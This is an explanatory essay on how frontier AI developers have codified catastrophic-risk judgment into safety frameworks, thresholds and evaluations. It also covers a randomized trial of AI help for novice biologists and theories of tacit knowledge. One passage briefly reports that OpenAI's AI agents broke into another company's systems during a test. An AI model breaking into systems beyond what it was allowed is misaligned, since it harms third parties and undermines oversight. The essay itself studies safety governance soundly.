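# How frontier AI risk judgment moves from individual experts to codified procedures

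## From expert opinion to written frameworks

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before releasing one, its developer has to judge whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, or cause one by acting on its own. Until 2023 that judgment rested mostly on the opinions of a few specialists. Since then the leading developers have written much of it into safety frameworks, which are published documents that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. This is an example of codification, or writing a judgment down as definitions, tests, thresholds or steps that someone other than its author can apply. Medicine and aviation went through similar changes decades earlier, and people there too argued about how much of the expert's skill the written version had captured.

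Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It could ask half a dozen security researchers to evaluate the model for a few weeks. They would read its outputs, try their own attacks, compare the results with what they have seen skilled hackers do, and tell the company's executives whether they would be comfortable with a release. Their opinion might well be right, but another company could not repeat the exercise and an outsider could not check it, because most of the reasoning behind the opinion would be unwritten.

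OpenAI faced much the same decision in the summer of 2026, about a model named Astra, and used its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to make it. The framework already described "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal.

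OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of the model that combined automated benchmarks with expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another set from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that V8's maintainers hadn't known about. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

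OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. A determination is a recorded decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and under the framework this one required the company to strengthen its safeguards both during development and before release. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The company also added monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It then judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released Astra on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

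Experts did plenty of the work here too. The framework changed the question they had to answer, and what followed from their answer.

### Before the frameworks

OpenAI had no written framework in 2019 when it decided how to release GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), in November. By then, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave outside researchers time to study the smaller versions. But OpenAI had published no threshold for stopping the next release, so outsiders couldn't tell what evidence it would have considered strong.

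OpenAI drew on a wider circle of experts for GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023. Before the release, the company recruited more than 50 outside specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to red-team the model, which means attacking it on purpose and reporting what went wrong. A chemist on such a team might ask the model for help with a dangerous synthesis and judge whether the answer would bring someone closer to carrying it out. Much of that judging draws on tacit knowledge, the things a skilled person knows how to do or notice but has not put, or cannot put, into words. An experienced chemist may see at once that a recipe would fail in the lab but have trouble saying how.

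OpenAI's staff then had to weigh these findings together. There was no published formula for this, so they relied on holistic judgment (called clinical judgment in the research literature), in which experts combine the evidence in their heads. The alternative is mechanical combination (also called actuarial or statistical prediction), in which a fixed formula or table turns the evidence into a verdict, so the same inputs always give the same output. For example, a developer would be combining evidence mechanically if it declared a model dangerous whenever the model passed four of six tests, regardless of what anyone thought of the results.

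Even skilled red-teamers can miss some of what a model can do. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* objected that no small team can draw out all of a model's capabilities in the way that the internet will after release. A company therefore has to assume that others will get further than its own testers did, and set its thresholds with that in mind. The objection applies to a framework's tests as much as to free-form expert opinion, but a company with a written threshold can lower it to allow for what its testers miss.

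### The first frameworks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required controls. OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's version on May 17.

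Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They agreed to state the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. When METR updated its comparison of the policies in 2025, it counted twelve developers that had published a framework.

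One company's habit of consulting the right people was developing into formal roles and procedures across the industry. Sociologists call this routinization, the transfer of authority or skill from particular people to established offices and procedures. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions and decides how to interpret the policy where it is unclear, and these duties stay with the role when the person holding it leaves.

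All three companies have since revised their texts. Anthropic's reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind's reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026, the fourth edition listed on its *Frontier safety* page. OpenAI released Astra under version 2, from April 2025. Two weeks before it designated the model as Critical, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

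### The five parts of a framework

The companies use different terms, but their frameworks have the same five parts: a threat model, a capability threshold, evaluations, required safeguards, and a person or body that decides.

A threat model describes how a harm would come about, including who would cause it, how the AI model would help them, and what obstacles they face now. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the threat meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, the company must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage). The harm must also have been impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up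 AI research. Because the capability must be measurable, a danger that nobody can yet test rigorously goes onto a secondary list of research topics, however grave it may be. Google DeepMind's list also includes harmful manipulation, the ability to change people's beliefs and behavior systematically in high-stakes settings, though the company marked that category as exploratory. Both companies consulted experts and published their lists, so anyone can see where they disagree.

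A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which the developer has to add safeguards or provide further justification. Some thresholds are nearly numerical. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons probably related to the automation. Other thresholds leave more to judgment. The biological threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is met by a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", so that expected harm rises at a severe scale. Someone has to choose the scenarios and decide how much uplift is enough. Nearly numerical thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded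 that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Evaluations are meant to show where a model stands relative to the threshold. Developers can't let a biological attack happen to measure how much a model contributes to it, so they rely on proxy tests, which measure something related to the danger instead. Some proxies are much better than others. An exercise in attacking a real browser closely resembles a real cyberattack, but answering a virology quiz is very different from building a working weapon.

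A company can fix its tests in advance or leave the choice to its staff. Anthropic's first policy used prespecified evaluations. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. It said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. OpenAI has moved partly in the other direction. It now releases models more often, so it wants evaluations it can run at that pace, with periodic deeper studies to validate them. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" designed to trigger before a model reaches the dangerous level. An alert starts an analysis and can be based on test results, expert assessments or other information. If the analysts find that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level, they may move the alert threshold.

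A company can set the safeguards it requires for a dangerous model through what lawyers call a rule or a standard. A rule fixes in advance what triggers an action, while a standard, such as "adequate" or "a strong argument", leaves that for someone to judge in each case. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Companies mix the two. For a model that reaches its biological threshold, Google DeepMind recommends a defined level of security against theft, with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. That is a rule, but the company may also proceed under a standard, if it "otherwise" judges its security adequate.

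OpenAI's rule looks stricter, because it requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes the specification, so it controls when the halt ends. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, and its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. That month, it held back its largest planned training run but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. How much of this response counts as a "halt" is open to interpretation.

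The frameworks differ in who makes the final decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must both approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier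 Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called its governance section thin.

A company can codify each of these parts precisely or loosely, independently of the others. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a cost ratio, and two named officers make the decision. But Anthropic recommends that a developer at that level make "a strong argument" for safety without defining how to measure its strength. Google DeepMind pairs a loosely worded biological threshold with a fairly detailed description of the security it recommends. In Astra's case, OpenAI had written the two conditions for the Critical level more than a year in advance, but it still had to judge whether one browser and one operating system, together with the benchmark results, amounted to "many" hardened systems. It also had to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, and its announcement does not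 identify who made that judgment.

A precise threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much discretion remains in the decision as a whole. When a company sets a precise rule for one part of the decision, the judgment it used to exercise there tends to move to an adjacent part, where it may be harder to see. An override is a decision-maker's departure from what the rule or formula prescribes in a particular case, so outsiders can recognize one only if there was a rule to depart from. If a framework asks only for a "strong" argument, an executive who accepts a weak one as strong has not overridden it in this sense.

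### From levels back to arguments

Codification has moved in both directions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The current policy, rewritten in February 2026, has no fixed lists of controls for future models because Anthropic had come to find such lists "overly rigid". The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out its evidence, reasoning and overall assessment of its models' risks.

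The template for this kind of document is the safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long relied on such arguments. Google DeepMind kept its capability levels and requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical one. The company also acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

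Making an argument for safety can itself become a required procedure. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Other professions have tried a similar method called structured professional judgment, which fixes the factors an expert must rate but leaves the final judgment to the expert. Psychologists use it to assess whether an offender is likely to be violent again. Anthropic's Risk Reports somewhat resemble this method, since the policy prescribes the topics the reports must cover but leaves the conclusion open.

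The companies that know these frameworks best have been tightening some parts and loosening others, sometimes in the same revision. Writing a judgment down lets other people repeat and check it, and makes it harder for a company to forget its promises when a competitor is about to release a model. But a written test can also miss problems its author did not think of, including some that a good red-teamer would have noticed quickly.

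## Turning a worry into a measurable threshold

One long-standing worry about frontier models is that they could help someone with basic scientific training obtain a biological weapon. It started as an opinion among biosecurity specialists, who might say that few people have ever had both the wish and the skill to make such a weapon, and that a patient, knowledgeable assistant could make the skill more common. A company can't act on the worry in that form because it doesn't specify which models are capable enough to matter or what kind of help counts. Making it testable takes several steps, each of which requires someone to decide what to keep and what to leave out.

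### From a worry to a sentence

The company starts with a threat model. At OpenAI, staff develop it with advice from outside experts, and the Safety Advisory Group approves it. It concerns terrorists who use known biological or chemical agents. Anthropic assumes that many people would get access to an unguarded model, more likely through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft. In May 2025 Anthropic relied on this assumption to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard at this level had to cover, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model would hardly change the risk.

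At this stage, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its secondary list, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Its biological category also covers chemical weapons, but the company prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for both.

Next, someone has to describe the level of ability that would make the threat real. The three companies put it differently:

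| Company | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with what | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" | No baseline stated | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
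| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

"Basic technical backgrounds" is among the easier phrases to apply, since Anthropic gives an example. But a physics graduate and a microbiology graduate both have science degrees, and only the microbiologist has spent years at a laboratory bench. "Significantly help" is harder to apply. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. The chance has doubled but is still tiny, and whether the increase is significant depends on how many people would try. Google DeepMind gets closer to the underlying concern by referring to expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. But someone then has to estimate that probability with very little history to go on.

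Anthropic is more specific about a second biological threshold, for novel weapons, which it revised in May 2026. It compares the model's help with what people could do using the best AI models of 2023. It also says that a "small number" of world-leading specialists means hundreds, and that the weapons could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. But it has become less specific about the word "catastrophic". The 2023 policy defined the term with numbers of deaths and dollars, while the current one uses it "in its plain meaning". Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes like these, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm", so its staff now also have to distinguish significant harm from severe harm.

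### From a sentence to a score

The next step is to write proxy tests. OpenAI had experts in the field write questions on five stages of an attack, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. To approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model, OpenAI gives these questions to a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound.

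OpenAI then picks "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached the dangerous level. The framework doesn't list them. Suppose the indicative threshold on a virology exam is 50%. If a model gets 45%, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it hasn't reached the dangerous level and recommend nothing further. If it gets 55%, the group can conclude that it has, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI says the determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a model could pass the indicative threshold without being judged to have reached the dangerous level.

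By this point, much of the original worry is missing, because an exam doesn't measure the attacker's motive or money, or whether a person could physically carry out the advice.

Models came to do very well on such exams. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, poses practical problems of the kind that arise in a virology laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the test. The model would have crossed a threshold set at expert performance.

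A low score on an easy exam is reassuring, because a model that fails it probably can't help a novice much. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because an attacker would need more than the answers. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* concedes that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get to a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied their stronger biological safeguards in 2025, before it was clear whether their models could help a novice much. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company's models had not reached its critical level. Because the companies use different thresholds and tests, they could disagree about the same model without any of them making a mistake.

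### Watching people try

The slower kind of test puts novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this sort, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, and all received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

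Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that represented the laboratory work of producing a virus. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each one came from.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, which is not a significant difference. There was no significant difference on any single task either, although the AI group did better on four of the five. The result closest to significance was for cell culture, the routine skill of keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group did (P = 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05). Among the 128 people who came to at least 35 sessions,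 the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

Other secondary results also favored the AI group. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, they also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). That interval ranges from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

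The trial was too small to settle much more than this. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the models of 2025 were harmless, but it does make a very large effect on these tasks unlikely, at least for novices using those models.

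Models that beat virologists on an exam gave beginners little help, partly because they often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and a novice may not know enough to notice. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty lay in skills that are easier to show than to describe. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

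Expert forecasts were also inaccurate. Subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help. A company that went back to relying on its advisers would have erred in the same direction as the exam.

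The laboratory trial is still only a proxy for a real attack, because Hong and colleagues supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and tested the steps separately instead of as one project. They published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and warned against using its results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Running such a trial before every release would delay each release by months, but without one a company would be relying on results from older models.

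Even if a perfect trial showed that the true effect was exactly 1.4, someone would still have to decide whether that counts as "significantly" helping.

### When a rule is worth writing

A trigger score that settled the matter automatically would be a rule in the legal sense. Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), describes a rule as a generalization that people follow even in cases where it doesn't serve its purpose. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs to spare its customers annoyance. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a quiet, well-trained dog, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about a customer who shouts.

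A virology exam is over-inclusive if it flags a model that knows a lot about laboratories but is little use to a beginner, and the trial suggests that some 2025 models may have fit that description. The exam can also be under-inclusive, clearing a model that does poorly on exam questions but is good at talking someone through a long procedure. Anthropic cited both problems when it dropped prespecified tests in 2024, saying that they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer from its testing method, because the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

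Schauer thinks a rule can be worth keeping even if it gives some wrong results, as long as the people who apply it would make worse mistakes using their own judgment.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the total effort that rules and standards require. Whoever writes a rule has to do the research before any case comes up. A standard takes less work to write but more to apply, because the people affected have to guess what it requires and a judge has to work it out afterwards. In simplified form, suppose a rule takes *F* more effort to write than a standard and saves *s* each time someone applies it, over *n* cases. The rule is worth writing if *n* × *s* is greater than *F*. Speed limits easily meet this condition because millions of drivers face much the same situation. When cases are rare and varied, most of the effort of writing a rule would go into situations that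 never arise.

Frontier releases look like the second kind of case. A developer might make a few a year, and they differ in what the model can do, which tools it has and who can use it. The developer also has to rewrite the rule whenever models become too capable for the existing test. On Kaplow's reasoning, a company should leave most of the release decision to a standard, as Anthropic now does.

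The case for a fixed score is stronger if one counts tests rather than releases. Google DeepMind checks many intermediate versions of a model for signs of new capabilities, and OpenAI runs its automated tests before every deployment that its framework covers. With a fixed score, they don't have to repeat the same argument each time. It therefore makes sense to use a numerical threshold for routine screening and reserve case-by-case judgment for the few models that trigger it, which is roughly what OpenAI does. Each developer currently writes its own thresholds, but developers could share the work of writing a good one by adopting it jointly.

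Kaplow's calculation works best when the judge has no stake in the case. An AI developer judges its own model, often with a launch date approaching. Schauer's argument for rules is strongest in this situation, and I don't think Kaplow's calculation can rebut it. How much discretion a threshold should leave depends heavily on how much one trusts the company using it.

### What experts want and what companies wrote

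Few specialists want AI companies to set thresholds alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds got the lowest average rating, −1.43. Respondents preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and civil society (1.08). They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

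Respondents were much less sure that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative. That statement averaged 0.62, and 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. The statement that a company should follow a strict rule never to deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold averaged 0.00, mainly because respondents thought current methods of estimating risk were unreliable. But a threshold without numbers is harder for an outsider to verify.

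For justifying a capability threshold, respondents preferred threat models (1.05) to studies of how much AI helps people (0.61), the kind Hong and colleagues later ran. They also agreed that the limits of existing evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21), though people in the private sector were less concerned about this (0.67) than everyone else (1.46). Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that they are.

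The published frameworks are vaguer than many of these experts would like. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Google DeepMind got 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

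The twelve companies scored lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. Their median score was 17%, and even combining their best answers gave only 39%. Eight scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, often because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful. None stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

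These scores measure how much a company has committed to in writing, not how safe it is. The researchers gave lower marks for discretionary language such as "may consider", so a company with a sensible but flexible standard can score lower than one with a firm but badly chosen rule. They could give credit for a clear threshold even if it was set too high to catch anything. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. Their organization, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, one of the twelve.

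### How medicine labels its evidence

Doctors also have to write rules when the evidence is poor. Many of their guideline panels use GRADE, a system that an international working group began developing in 2000. A panel using it rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and separately rates its recommendation as strong or weak.

Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise or inconsistent results, and indirectness, meaning that the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones the panel cares about. The panel also considers the balance of benefits and harms, patients' values, and costs when it decides how strong its recommendation should be. Experts interpret the evidence and make the recommendation,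 but their opinion doesn't count as a category of evidence, and readers can see how much evidence the experts had.

The two ratings can be far apart. In 2006 a World Health Organization panel strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for people with H5N1 bird flu, although it rated the quality of the evidence as very low. Nobody had run a trial in such patients, but the disease was killing more than half of those known to have it, and the drug's side effects were mild by comparison.

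An AI company could treat the biological threshold in the same way. The trial by Hong and colleagues would start at high certainty because it was randomized. A panel would probably lower that rating for imprecision, given the wide interval, and for indirectness, given the older models and simplified tasks. It might rate the certainty of the exam scores even lower, since they involve no novices. The company could still strongly recommend safeguards because the possible harm is large. Readers would then know that the company had acted on weak evidence for a good reason, which they can't learn from a statement that a model has or hasn't crossed the threshold.

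GRADE has weaknesses. Two panels can rate the same evidence differently, and panels allowed to make strong recommendations on weak evidence may do so too often. Alexander and colleagues found in 2014 that more than half of the World Health Organization's strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty, and not all of those concerned emergencies like bird flu. The researchers could count these cases because the panels had recorded both the strength of each recommendation and the certainty of its evidence.

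## What experts know and written procedures leave out

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how they recognize it.

Polanyi also wrote about riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs to turn only a quarter as sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and reading it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

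If evaluating an AI model takes skills of this kind, a company could follow its safety framework exactly and still get a wrong answer because the testers lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. How serious that problem is depends on why the knowledge is unwritten.

### Copying a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied what happens when scientists try to work from written instructions. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first got one to work in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

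In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and, later, people at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one. Even then, their first attempts often failed. Another group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't find out why it didn't work, and gave up.

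Collins explained one common cause of failure in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance (it resists rapid changes in current). Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the heavy capacitor up near the electrode. But a circuit diagram shows which parts are connected, not how far apart they are, so people working from the diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

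Instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory sent out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one recipient found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the struggling laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

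Some of the silence was deliberate. The universities were competing with each other, and their scientists often answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything else. But the scientists couldn't have written complete instructions even if they had wanted to, because they didn't fully understand their own lasers. One had four conflicting theories of how the device worked.

### Measuring a crystal

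*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a harder case. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, indicates how long it keeps ringing once something sets it vibrating. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

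In 1998 members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he looked through the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists had watched him work and believed him, though an outsider might have found his reply suspicious. He returned in June 1999 with another piece, and after a week they measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

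The hard part was hanging the crystal so that almost none of its energy leaked away. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, while Checkhov used fine Chinese silk and hung the crystal on a much shorter loop. The thread also needed a little grease. The Russians had mentioned pork fat in a book, but there are no words for exactly the right amount. The crystal wobbled if there was too much, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose.

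The Glasgow physicists thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value if they got it several times in one morning, but Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a value.

Collins chose experimental physics because practical skill is easy to see there. He studied only about a dozen laboratories in the laser case and one measurement in the sapphire case. His studies show that written instructions can be insufficient, but not how often they are.

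### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later concluded that he had been mixing several things together. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates them into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or it may not occur to them that anyone else needs to know. The length of the laser's wire is an example.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Scientists may be able to describe how the body balances, and engineers may be able to build a machine that does it, but a person still has to practise to learn.

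Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can acquire only by living in a community. Cycling through city traffic requires some of it, because a cyclist has to know what drivers expect, and the conventions differ from city to city.

Most skills involve all three. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how much a loaf can acceptably vary requires collective knowledge. Collins thinks people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do this for the collective kind.

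Collective tacit knowledge is the most disputed kind. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins confuses "collective" with "social". It argues that his evidence shows people learn such things from one another, not that a group knows anything beyond what its members know. The dispute makes little difference to someone writing a safety procedure, because on either view a newcomer has to spend time with people who already have the skill.

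### Is it tacit, or has nobody written it down?

Some economists suspected that the idea of tacit knowledge was overused. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that much supposedly tacit knowledge is unwritten only because writing it down would cost more than it was worth. In other cases a codebook exists, such as a manual or an agreed set of definitions, but the experts learned it so thoroughly that they no longer open it. An observer may then wrongly conclude that their skill can't be put into words.

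The laser study partly supports them. Collins himself now says that much of what the builders knew was relational. By 1974 someone had published a far more detailed article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite. The authors had been unusually thorough, but they still hadn't anticipated everything this reader would need to ask.

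*Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* recounts a more basic difficulty that Paul Duguid raised in 2005. A written message must either contain everything a reader needs to understand it or rely on a codebook. But a codebook is also a written message, so the reader needs a way to understand it too. Collins made a similar point about algebra in 1974. A list of every correct use of the symbol *x* so far wouldn't tell a student how to use it in a new equation.

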